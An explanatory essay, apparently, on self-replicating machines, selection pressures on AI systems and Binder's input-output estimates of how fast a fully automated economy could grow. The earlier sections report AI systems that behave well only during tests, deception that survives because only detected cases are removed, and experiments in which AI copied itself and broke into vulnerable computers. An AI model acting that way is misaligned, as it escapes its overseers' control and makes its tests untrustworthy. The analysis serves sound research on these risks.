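An altered machine threatens the economy only if its descendants inherit the alteration. *Self-Replicating Language Models* notes that a lineage that copies itself perfectly no longer evolves. Ely and Szentes's argument requires at least one copying error, followed by many generations that copy the error faithfully. In their model, each machine loads its own software onto the hardware it builds, so its descendants inherit the error. If owners loaded a verified master copy instead, an altered machine would build ordinary descendants, and its extra copies would not spread the fault. Rana and Singh's proposal for signed agent variants that developers can revoke would work in a similar way.

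The model also rules out repairs, since people can't modify a machine's software. This matters most in the machine-only economy, where machines and electricity are free but consumption goods, if anyone had them, would sell for 1. Someone who could restore the original software on one machine could give it a full unit of electricity, get a replacement machine and a unit of consumption goods, and make a profit of 1. Every owner would have the same incentive. The collapse of consumption can last only if nobody can reprogram a machine or find one that people can operate themselves.

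Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft of the paper, suggested other modifications. One was to let costs rise with scale, which would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. This would restrain a machine that tries to build two copies, but it would do little to restrain one with h = 1.01, which has to divert only another 0.01 units of its output of 2, or 0.02 if the extra hardware costs twice as much. Another was to offer machines contracts that reward them for producing what people want. This could work if the software responds to rewards, but this model represents software as just a number. The post also raised the possibility that machines might reproduce at the expense of other machines rather than of people.

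The largest difference from the growth models is that this economy doesn't grow. Each machine replaces itself, and the fixed supply of electricity limits how many there can be. In an economy with Y = AK + BL and no such limit, selection would favor machines with a higher s, the share of output they reinvest. In the earlier example with 15% growth, ordinary machines reinvest half of their output. A line of machines that reinvested 51% would grow by 15.5% a year, and one that reinvested everything would grow by 40%. The faster lines would eventually make up nearly all machines, and the share of output going to consumers would fall towards zero.

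But the ordinary machines would still grow at 15% a year, and so would their output of consumption goods. The faster lines would take nothing away from people unless both needed the same scarce input. In Ely and Szentes's model that input is electricity, and competition for it turns a falling share of output into an absolute loss. If the electricity supply could expand along with the machines, the outcome would be less severe, but the faster lines would keep their advantage.

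### Do AI systems undergo this kind of selection?

Natural selection requires things that copy themselves, differ from one another, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer copies because of those differences. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that AI already meets these conditions, because developers copy models, the models vary, and people are more likely to reuse and refine the ones that perform well. Dogs and wheat also evolve by selection under this standard without having taken over the economy, so the dispute is about whether selection by people leads to the same results as selection in the wild.

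The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among companies and armies would favour AI systems that are selfish and seek power. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that selection becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners take more control of it, which leaves less reason to expect the traits that evolve in the wild. They compare AI development to domestication, because developers decide which systems to copy and can choose docile and obedient ones, even in a ruthless market. They accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision, which they call "going feral", could be a grave danger.

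Ely and Szentes's economy is a mixed case. It resembles domestication because every machine has a human owner who wants profit, chooses how much electricity to give it, and can switch it off. But the machines still reproduce at people's expense, because owners select on an imperfect measure and none of them has a reason to cull a machine that looks normal. Domestication protects people only if breeders measure the right trait and are willing to act on what they find.

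In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think current research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. Experiments with digital organisms have shown that selfish replication leads to cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems. In one of these experiments, Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved that no one had designed.

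They also think domestication is a misleading comparison. Farmers bred animals for milk, meat or coat colour, traits that had little effect on how easily people could control them. Developers breed AI for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at escaping control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. On this view, a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

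The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can only choose moves. An AI agent that writes code and rents servers has far more ways to affect how many copies of it exist. Still, Boudry is right that ability and motive are separate. Neither matters in Ely and Szentes's model, where a machine with h = 1.01 is no cleverer than the others and has no goals.

This weakens another of Boudry's arguments. In *What Does AI Want?*, he writes that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, since its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. He thinks that what looks like deception is the model continuing a story as its training text would. But selection can favour a trait without anyone having a stake in it, and much of the selection happens before deployment, when developers test several versions and release one. A version that behaves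 well only during tests has an advantage at that point, whatever causes the behaviour. Boudry adds that laboratories retrain models that they catch deceiving people, so deception should lower a model's chances. As with the noisy readings, though, this removes only the cases that developers detect.

Biologists know this problem from antibiotics. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps to escape that control. It also warns that because AI and humans share resources, an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert some of what people need to survive. Ely and Szentes's fixed supply of electricity is a simple case of this.

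Perfection may not be necessary, though. The scrapping rule in the triangular example lets nearly all machines with h = 1.01 through and destroys some sound ones, but it works because it removes slightly more of the altered machines than their advantage can replace. Boudry makes a related point about computer viruses, some of which alter their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have never eliminated them, but decades of competition haven't produced a catastrophe. Viruses have so far spread mostly through the efforts of human programmers, so this is limited evidence about software that improves itself.

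Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) raises a problem that no scrapping rule of this kind would solve. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that breeders chose dogs this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is a good answer for a trait like h, which shows a little in every generation and so can be detected by repeated measurement, but a poor one for a fault that appears once in a million cases. An economy may not recover from a single such fault, as a breeder could from one bad dog.

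The two sides disagree most about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in which they broke into vulnerable computers to do so. They consider this self-copying a possible route into the ecosystem scenario rather than a product of evolution. They also cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and keeps promising versions to rewrite again. Boudry observes that people chose the coding tests used to judge the versions, so the process is closer to corn breeding than to the evolution of bacteria in the wild. Both sides would ban releasing self-replicating agents into open environments.

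These experiments involve copying software onto existing hardware. For Ely and Szentes's result to apply to the machine stock, the software on a machine would also have to influence how much new hardware gets built and what software that hardware runs. A language model that breaks into a server can affect what that server runs, but not how much new hardware gets built. An AI system that planned production for a chip factory, ordered its equipment and installed itself on the chips would influence both. Rana and Singh suggest checking AI deployments for a similar loop by looking for the ability to create new copies, inheritance of changes, sources of variation, selection pressures, and access to outside resources such as cloud computing or robots.

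How machines obtain energy may matter as much as whether they can copy themselves. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-replicating programs had to solve tasks together to get energy, and they ended up with strategies that didn't involve destroying one another. In Ely and Szentes's economy, by contrast, an altered machine that passes for an ordinary one gets the usual amount of electricity no matter how little it does for consumers. When buyers can read the software and set the right prices, electricity goes only to machines whose useful output covers its price, and over-reproduction stops. An owner who can't read the software could still meter what each machine delivers to customers and supply electricity in proportion. A machine that diverted 1% more of its output to copies would then get slightly less power to build them, although metering errors would again hide the smallest differences.

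## How fast could a fully automated industry double?

The stock of machines in Ely and Szentes's economy can't grow, because the electricity supply is fixed. If machines can also build power plants, mines and steel mills, the stock can grow, and how fast depends on how much equipment each of those industries needs. Von Neumann worked out the theory in the 1930s, and most of the numbers needed to calculate the growth rate are now available in government statistics.

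### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Von Neumann (1945; German original 1937), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, described an economy as a list of processes, each of which turns one bundle of goods into another over one period. A steel mill, for example, takes in ore, coal and a furnace, and yields steel and a furnace that is one period older. In this model, doubling a process's inputs doubles its outputs, and natural resources never run out.

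The outputs of one period become the inputs of the next. An economy that grows by 10% a period in constant proportions must therefore end each period with at least 1.1 units of every good for each unit it put in. If it makes 1.5 units of steel but only 1.05 units of copper for each unit put in, it can't grow that fast. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate that some combination of processes can sustain for every good at once when the economy reinvests everything beyond its running needs. Von Neumann proved that such a rate exists and that it equals the interest rate when competition removes all profit beyond interest.

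He counted workers' food and other necessities among the inputs, and assumed that the economy could always get more workers by supplying these. That is an odd assumption about people, but it suits robots rather well, because an economy can add robots just by making the parts and assembling them.

Growth is slower if the owners of the equipment consume some of their profits. *Von Neumann System*, a page on the HET Website about the history of economic thought, describes a version of the model in which growth equals the interest rate multiplied by the share of profits that owners save. With an interest rate of 80% and half of profits saved, the economy grows at 40%.

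Another complication, reviewed in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* (Zalai, 2004), is that the growth rate may not be unique if some industries don't need the others' products. Full automation creates such a division. Bakeries need machines, but machine makers don't need bread once machines do all the work, so the fastest-growing economy leaves out the bakeries.

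### A machine sector and a power sector

A two-sector example shows how the growth rate arises. The machine sector needs *b*₁ machines and *a* units of electricity for each machine it builds per year. The power sector needs *b*₂ machines for each unit of electricity it generates per year.

To build X machines a year, the machine sector needs b₁X machines and aX units of electricity. Generating that electricity takes another a·b₂X machines. The whole stock is therefore (b₁ + a·b₂)X machines, and it adds X machines a year, so

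g = 1/(b₁ + a·b₂)

With b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 and a = 1, growth is 1.0 a year and the stock doubles in about 0.69 years. Half of the machines work in each sector. If power plants need three times as much equipment (b₂ = 1.5), growth halves to 0.5 a year, and three-quarters of the machines now generate power. Improving the machine sector can't fully make up for that, because growth would reach only 0.67 a year even if b₁ fell to zero.

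In the earlier formula g = sA − d, A was the number of machines that one machine could build in a year. The two-sector formula gives A = 1/(b₁ + a·b₂), and wear still lowers the growth rate by d.

Growth also depends on how machines are divided among tasks. Suppose b₂ is 0.5 again, but only 100 of 1,000 machines generate power. They produce 200 units of electricity, enough to build 200 machines a year, although the other 900 machines could build 1,800. Growth therefore starts at 20% a year instead of 100%. Today's economy, built largely to serve consumers, would begin with imbalances like this.

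The same numbers show why the interest rate equals the growth rate. At an interest rate of 100% a year, a unit of electricity costs half a machine, which is the interest on the half machine that generates it. Building a machine then costs half a machine in interest and half a machine in electricity, for a total of one machine. If the interest rate were lower, building machines would earn a profit, and investors would bid the rate up.

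### From input-output tables to a growth rate

A real economy has hundreds of industries that buy from one another. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that the projection came within a couple of percentage points. This result supports the method, but the economy changed far less over those five years than it would under full automation.

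Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's idea to American tables in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The tables are for 2017, the latest year available at this level of detail, and he used 398 sectors. If x lists the yearly output of every sector, then in an economy without consumption or trade

x = Mx + Wx + gKx

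Mx is the materials and services the sectors use up, such as the electricity that goes into aluminium. Wx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment and buildings. K lists the equipment and buildings each sector needs per dollar of yearly output, so gKx is what the economy must add each year to grow at rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some set of outputs x satisfies the equation, and a computer can find it as an eigenvalue. With two goods and no wear, this rate is given by the formula above.

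Table K is the weakest part of the data. Binder had equipment figures for only about 70 groups of industries, so he assigned each detailed sector the average of its group. His data therefore show chip factories using the same amount of equipment per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry, although chip making requires an unusually large amount. He also added about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, which private industry uses but doesn't own.

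### The cost of replacing workers

If labour cost nothing and factories kept their current hours, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year. Binder then added two sectors, one that builds robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every sector buys compute in proportion to its wage bill, and sectors that do physical work also buy robots.

He assumed that a humanoid body costs $30,000 in mass production because it uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. A robot can work nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time worker works about 2,000, so each robot replaces about four people. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, enough to pay for the body in six weeks.

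For compute, Binder used Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 1 PFLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ calculations per second, is enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips delivers about 30 PFLOP/s and costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment. Since people work less than a quarter of the time, one server could replace about 130 workers. It costs about 5% of what those workers earn in a year.

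With both costs included, growth at present hours falls only from 0.61 to 0.56. But in Binder's detailed calculation, a tenfold increase in these prices cuts the rate from 0.79 to 0.46 when factories run around the clock with normal stoppages, although he writes that such an increase wouldn't affect growth significantly. The doubling time rises from under eleven months to a year and a half. Carlsmith's plausible range also spans a factor of 10,000. If matching a worker took 100 times the central estimate, a server would replace one or two workers instead of 130, and would cost nearly five years' wages for each worker replaced.

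### How many hours the factories run

A factory that runs at night as well as by day gets more output from the same equipment. Binder used Census Bureau surveys of manufacturing plants, with other data for mines, utilities and construction, to compare four levels of utilisation:

- At current utilisation, plants produce what they actually produce now.
- At full production, they keep their existing shifts but leave no machine idle during them.
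- At emergency utilisation, they run day and night as in a wartime mobilisation, but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.
- At 168 hours a week, they never stop at all.

The growth rates below are per year, and each row adds an assumption to the rows above it.

| Assumption | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
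| Robots and compute cost money | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before consumption is deducted, the economy grows at 0.59 a year at emergency utilisation and doubles in 1.2 years. Running every hour of the week raises the rate to 0.95 and cuts the doubling time to nine months. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two, since robots could change tools quickly but equipment would still have to cool. Even at today's utilisation, the economy would double in about a year and a half.

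The table assumes that equipment wears out with age, regardless of how heavily it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilisation and about 9 points lower at 168 hours a week.

### Poorer ores

As an economy uses up its best deposits, miners have to dig more rock for each ton of metal. The amount of rock is inversely proportional to the ore's grade, so halving the grade roughly doubles the equipment a mine needs for the same output.

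Copper is the most worrying of the major metals. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment and buildings would require mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that in an economy five times today's size, the marginal ore would contain 0.25% copper and mines would need twice as much equipment per ton. At ten times today's size, it would contain about 0.15% and mines would need 3.3 times as much. At around 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and is dispersed within the minerals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

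An economy growing at 0.59 a year expands tenfold in under four years, so it would approach that limit quickly and have to start replacing copper almost immediately. Aluminium could take over much of the wiring. Its ore is plentiful, and although an aluminium conductor needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, it weighs only half as much. Iron, which matters most for construction and machinery, is also plentiful.

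Dysprosium, which helps strong magnets withstand heat, is a narrower problem for robots and electric motors. It occurs mixed with other rare earth metals in fixed proportions, so greatly increasing the supply could require mining and processing 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium itself. An economy could accept this extra work for a small but necessary input.

Higher costs for metals reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy. Most of the drop from 0.79 to 0.70 in the table comes from oil and gas. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building four times today's stock of equipment and structures would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas needed five times as much equipment as now, growth would fall to 0.58, even before accounting for construction delays. An economy that switched to solar or nuclear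 power would avoid this problem but grow more slowly than one with cheap fossil fuels.

### Waiting for new factories

A half-built factory uses up steel and machinery without producing anything. Waiting a year for it to be finished means losing little growth in an economy that grows by 2% a year, but in one that doubles every year, it means losing half of the growth that the materials could have supported.

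In a one-sector economy, if machines could grow at rate A without delays, and each new machine takes τ years to enter service, the growth rate satisfies

g = A·e^(−gτ)

With A = 1 and a delay of half a year, g is 0.70. Doubling A to 2 raises g only to 1.13, because the same delay reduces growth more when everything else is faster. Once the delay is long compared with the doubling time, better machines hardly raise g, and faster construction raises it more.

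Binder assumed an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which lowers growth at emergency utilisation from 0.70 to 0.59 a year. Because builders add materials gradually, the average ton is in place for about half of the construction period before the building is finished, so a six-month delay corresponds to a project that takes a year. Most factories take one to two years to build today, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. With an average delay of two years for buildings, and without the extra mining costs, growth would be about 0.48 a year. Slow construction alone therefore wouldn't bring growth down close to present rates.

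### What people consume

The last row of the table comes from the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The planner chooses a growth rate of

g = (r − ρ)/η

where r is the growth rate under full reinvestment and ρ is how much people discount the future each year. The third quantity, η, measures how quickly additional consumption loses value as people get richer. Binder's figures match ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5. Growth then falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year at emergency utilisation, with a doubling time of 2.2 years, and from 0.95 to 0.57 at 168 hours a week, with a doubling time of 1.2 years.

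Under these preferences, a little more than half of the output left after replacing worn-out equipment goes into growth. In a simpler calculation, Binder assumes the economy reinvests exactly half and finds that it doubles every 20 months. Consumption doubles at the same rate, so people soon consume more than they would have if they had reinvested nothing.

The doubling time depends heavily on how much of their output people save. Americans consume about four-fifths of output today. If they continued to do so, even a fully automated economy would grow by at most 12% a year at emergency utilisation and take about six years or more to double. Binder thinks competition would push the reinvested share up. If two equal countries can each grow at 0.80 a year under full reinvestment, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the industry of the second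 after two years. Faster-reproducing lines of machines had the same advantage over ordinary ones, but here governments or firms choose to grow faster.

### What the fastest-growing economy makes

An economy growing at its maximum rate makes very little that a household would want to buy. Binder calculated each industry's share of output, at today's prices:

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
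|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Together these industries make up 64% of output, while the ones that already exist account for about 10% of the American economy today. Machinery's share grows the most, to 16 times its current level. Prices would change a great deal, so the shares only roughly indicate how much of each thing the economy would build.

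Robots and data centres do all the work but are less than 2% of the total, so moderate changes in their cost have moderate effects. Most of the effort goes into the buildings, machine tools and metal that the robots work with. As in Trammell and Korinek's case of automated capital goods, Binder's growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. Growth rates averaged 0.54 a year, the same as the United States figure, and ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. He left out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose much higher rates he attributed to problems in the data. Coarser tables seem to give slightly lower rates, since the detailed American tables gave 0.61. The comparison rules out an American peculiarity,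 but not an error that all the tables share, such as equipment use that no statistical office records.

### Changing how things are made

All of these results assume the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In a fully automated economy, labour would be cheap and interest rates would be close to the growth rate. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore estimates how much faster the economy could grow if firms changed their methods without inventing anything. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months.

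The calculation starts from 0.68 a year, with separate delays for each sector and construction as fast as the best current projects. Unlike the 0.59 above, it doesn't include the extra cost of mining. Binder then considered four changes:

- Firms stop paying for things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. This alone raises growth to 0.88 a year.
- Average plants catch up part of the way with the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributed about a third of the gap between good and bad plants to things that AI could improve, such as management.
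- Firms build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when interest is 5%, but if the economy doubles every year, it will have grown a billionfold by the time the machine retires. Nearly all of the machine's useful life then comes when it hardly matters.
- Firms use more labour and less equipment, since robots and compute can do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage.

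All four together give 1.28 a year, or 1.41 with more aggressive assumptions about short-lived equipment.

Removing offices and cabs is the most reliable of these, and Binder is also most confident in it. The figures for how far engineers could cut down each kind of equipment are much less reliable, because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated the upper limits from the main components of each, with no measurements to check them against. The estimates of how easily firms can swap equipment for labour come from small changes in wages, but Binder applied them to a fall of more than 90%.

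We can partly check the last change against historical data. Binder calculates that the growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, when the American input-output tables begin. Over that period, manufacturers replaced workers with machines. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the amount of equipment needed per unit of output, which limits self-replication. A steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery is a poor investment at today's wages, but would be a good one if the workers were cheap robots.

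Binder therefore let the model use the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. He treated each year as a separate economy with its own suppliers, but had them all buy robots and compute from the 2017 economy. Otherwise, they could trade only goods that had changed little enough to compare, which came from 97 of the 398 sectors. Growth is 1.12 a year, a doubling time of about seven and a half months, if the economies trade only goods that can be compared in physical units, such as tons of metal or kilowatt-hours, and firms also drop the costs of human presence. It reaches 1.69 to 1.84 with trade in goods from all 97 sectors and the changes to management and durability, but the 1.12 figure rests on better comparisons.

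### Robot doubling times

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated that robot factories could initially reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology and AI doing all the cognitive work. This is similar to Binder's estimate, which is encouraging, but the two are not entirely independent, since Davidson commented on Binder's work and both assume full automation with existing technology.

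Their estimate of the ultimate speed is very different, arguing that tiny machines could eventually copy themselves within days or weeks, based on experience curves and comparisons with living things. An experience curve describes how a product's cost falls by a steady percentage each time its makers double their cumulative output. As an illustration, suppose replication starts at one year and each doubling of the machine stock takes 20% less time than the one before. After ten doublings the machines replicate in under six weeks, and all ten take about four and a half years instead of ten.

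Experience curves are reliable for some products over the range that people have observed, but this argument extends them far beyond it. Some algae double within hours, which shows that chemistry allows very fast replication, but algae don't have to make steel, motors or computer chips. An engineer who commented on Part 3 suggested having miniature machines replicate first and then build full-sized ones. Many industrial processes run five times as fast if everything is five times smaller, which would let a miniature machine shop double in about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way, so the whole production chain might not either.

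Davidson and Hadshar's one-year figure and Binder's calculations are estimates of how fast industry could grow if AI and robots could already do the work, not of whether that will happen. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show that such an explosion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He describes the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation won't occur, and accepts that it may be right.

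Input-output tables can also measure how far off full automation is. In a 2025 interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell described tracing each dollar of a product's price back through its suppliers to find how much pays for capital and how much for labour. If labour's share fell to zero, production could continue without any people. For semiconductors the split is about half and half, and it has hardly changed. The detailed tables appear only every five years, so they would be slow to show a sudden change.

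### Why physical output isn't GDP

Doubling physical output wouldn't necessarily double gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size. GDP adds up goods by their prices, and machines that make machines would change those prices enormously.

Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by roughly averaging the growth of all goods, weighted by what people currently spend on them. Suppose that manufactured goods make up a tenth of spending, and that every year their quantity doubles and their price halves, so they remain a tenth of spending. If nothing else grows, real GDP grows at 0.1 × ln 2, or about 7% a year. After ten years factories make 1,024 times as many goods, but real GDP has only doubled. If statisticians valued everything at first-year prices instead, they would report that the economy had grown 103-fold.

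Measured real GDP growth can also depend on the order of events. In the same interview, Trammell imagined two histories of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025, but in which people invent the microwave and the iPhone at different times. Measured growth over the 75 years can differ between them because the weight of each good depends on how much people were spending on it while its output was growing. The difference disappears only under very restrictive assumptions about people's tastes.

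Higher measured consumption does not always make people proportionally better off. Trammell gives the example of an economy in which horses are the only consumer good. Each doubling of the number of horses doubles measured consumption, yet someone might prefer an ordinary modern standard of living to any number of horses. An economy that makes vast quantities of the goods of 2017 could have the same limitation.

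Binder therefore does not try to convert his growth rates into GDP. He argues that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds rather than on the price of its output. Its demand for copper and electricity also depends on the number of machines, not their price.

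## How long would today's economy take to reach that speed?

Binder's growth rate of roughly 0.6 a year applies to an economy that mostly makes machinery, metal and buildings, whereas the American economy mostly makes consumer goods and services. To grow that fast, the United States would have to raise machinery from 1.1% of output to 17%. Machine makers would have to double their output about four times while the rest of the economy didn't grow at all. To do that, they would need machine tools, steel and factory buildings from industries that are also too small.

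Existing buildings and equipment wouldn't shorten the time much. The American economy has about $50 trillion worth, but most are in housing, offices, shops and healthcare. Binder tested letting a planner demolish some of them and reuse the parts. This saved a few months at most, even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of their value. Most of these buildings are in use, and little of a house can be used to build a steel mill.

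### Growing from a small seed

A simple model gives a first idea of how long the change would take. Suppose the existing economy produces Y a year and invests a share f of it in a separate, fully automated sector. That sector reinvests everything it makes and can grow at a rate λ without outside help. If K is its stock of machines and buildings, the stock grows from both sources:

dK/dt = λK + fY

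Starting from nothing, the stock after t years is K = (fY/λ)(e^(λt) − 1). Let κ be the amount of capital that produces one unit of output a year. The automated sector then matches the old economy when K = κY, and total output has doubled. Solving for t gives

t = (1/λ) · ln(1 + λκ/f)

The table shows how many years this takes if κ is 3, meaning that three dollars of machines and buildings produce one dollar of output a year.

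| Share of output invested (f) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

A sector that gets 0.1% of output and grows at 1.2 a year finishes slightly ahead of one that gets 13% and grows at 0.3, because growing four times as fast makes up for an investment 130 times smaller. Halving the share f leaves the sector about one doubling behind, a delay of 1.2 years when the growth rate λ is 0.6. A lower λ makes every doubling take longer.

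The top row is close to the most the United States could invest now. Private investment is about 18% of GDP, and about 13% of GDP goes into physical things such as equipment, factories and housing. Most of the growth comes late. With f at 13% and λ at 0.6, the automated sector produces 6% as much as the old economy after one year and 36% after three years, and catches up after four and a half.

This model makes the start look too easy because it assumes a dollar of investment can buy whatever the automated sector needs. Some of that 13% currently pays for houses. The builders could build factories instead, but the machine tools to equip them would have to be made first.

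### Seventy-one industries

Binder therefore also modelled the transition with input-output tables, using 71 industries because the 398-sector version took too long to solve. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. The planner can build new capacity only from the goods left over after industries have taken their materials, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied consumers. Consumption and net exports stay at their present levels.

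The output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because it is now so small compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which include electricity, take the longest, because they are already a large industry and need a lot of equipment to expand. Binder considers utility output the best single measure of the whole economy's size, because everything needs energy. The table shows how many years utility output takes to reach two, four and eight times its present level if new capacity takes no time to build.

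| Assumption | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current utilisation | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and compute cost money, current utilisation | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and compute cost money, emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In the last row, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached its maximum growth rate, which in this coarser model is 0.71 a year, or one doubling in just under a year.

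### Why the planner starts with machinery

Over a long enough period, the planner's choices mostly don't depend on what people want in the end, whether that is electricity, houses or shoes. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in twenty years should first build up machinery, metals and power in the mix that grows fastest, let them multiply, and switch to shoe factories only near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll road, because a driver on a long journey does much the same. The driver heads for the motorway even if the nearest entrance is in the wrong direction, stays on it for most of the trip, and leaves it near the destination.

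The two-sector economy from earlier shows how an unbalanced economy can reach full speed. It had 1,000 machines, of which 100 generated power and 900 built machines, and the shortage of power held growth to 20% a year. If existing machines cannot switch sectors, the planner should send every new one to the power sector. The number of power machines then grows at a continuous rate of 200% a year and reaches 900 after 1.1 years. The economy now has 1,800 machines, split evenly between the sectors, and both sectors grow at 100% a year from then on. It is about half a year behind an economy that started with the same number of machines in the right balance.

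The theorem doesn't apply over short periods. A government that wanted tanks within two years would build tank factories at once, and an investor who expected the boom to end soon wouldn't pay for a mine. Binder's planner also knows exactly what is coming and guarantees that nobody's consumption falls. In a market, investors would have to outbid consumers for steel, machinery and construction workers. Binder therefore expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and thinks factory employment might rise during the boom.

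### Construction delays and saving

The figures above leave out construction time. Binder puts the average delay before new capacity starts work at 0.3 to 0.5 years, assuming that robots build around the clock at about the speed of today's best projects. This delay raises the time utilities take to first double from 2.4 years to about four. People would probably also want to consume more as output grew. The next table shows how many years utilities would take to first double at emergency utilisation, with both effects included.

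| Share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

With half of output invested and a half-year delay, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years. Investing more than about 70% doesn't speed things up, because the industries that make capital goods are already expanding as fast as they can.

Binder puts the first doubling at roughly four to five years, but this depends on factories running day and night from the start. At current utilisation, it takes 4.3 years even with no delays. If a half-year delay added as much time at current utilisation as it does at emergency utilisation, the total would be about six years. The model also starts with mature automation in every industry. Hesitant investors might add time, and so would failures at the first automated building sites. But firms would probably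 have automated a good deal before the last jobs were automated, so they would start with more of the right equipment.

### AI that directs human workers

Software might be able to plan and supervise physical work before robots can do it. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes a first stage in which people still do the lifting, fitting and welding, but AI tells them how. Workers would carry phones or other sensors so that AI could watch and advise them as they worked. AI would also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and would coordinate large projects by adjusting the plan as work progressed. Because this needs no new hardware beyond sensors and compute, firms could in principle adopt it quickly.

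Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

- Better-directed workers produce twice as much. Within a firm, the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better-run organisations produce three times as much, which is roughly the gap between top firms and the average firm.
- Twice as many people do manual work, because AI has taken over their office jobs.

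Together these make twelve, which they round down to ten. They present it as a rough guess, and there are good reasons to think it's too high.

One is that the first two gains overlap. Top firms are more productive partly because they have better workers and equipment, so bringing every worker up to the best standard would already close some of the gap between firms. Binder's comparison of plants that use the same inputs suggests that better organisation would raise output by only about a sixth (a third of the 50% gap between top and average plants), instead of tripling it.

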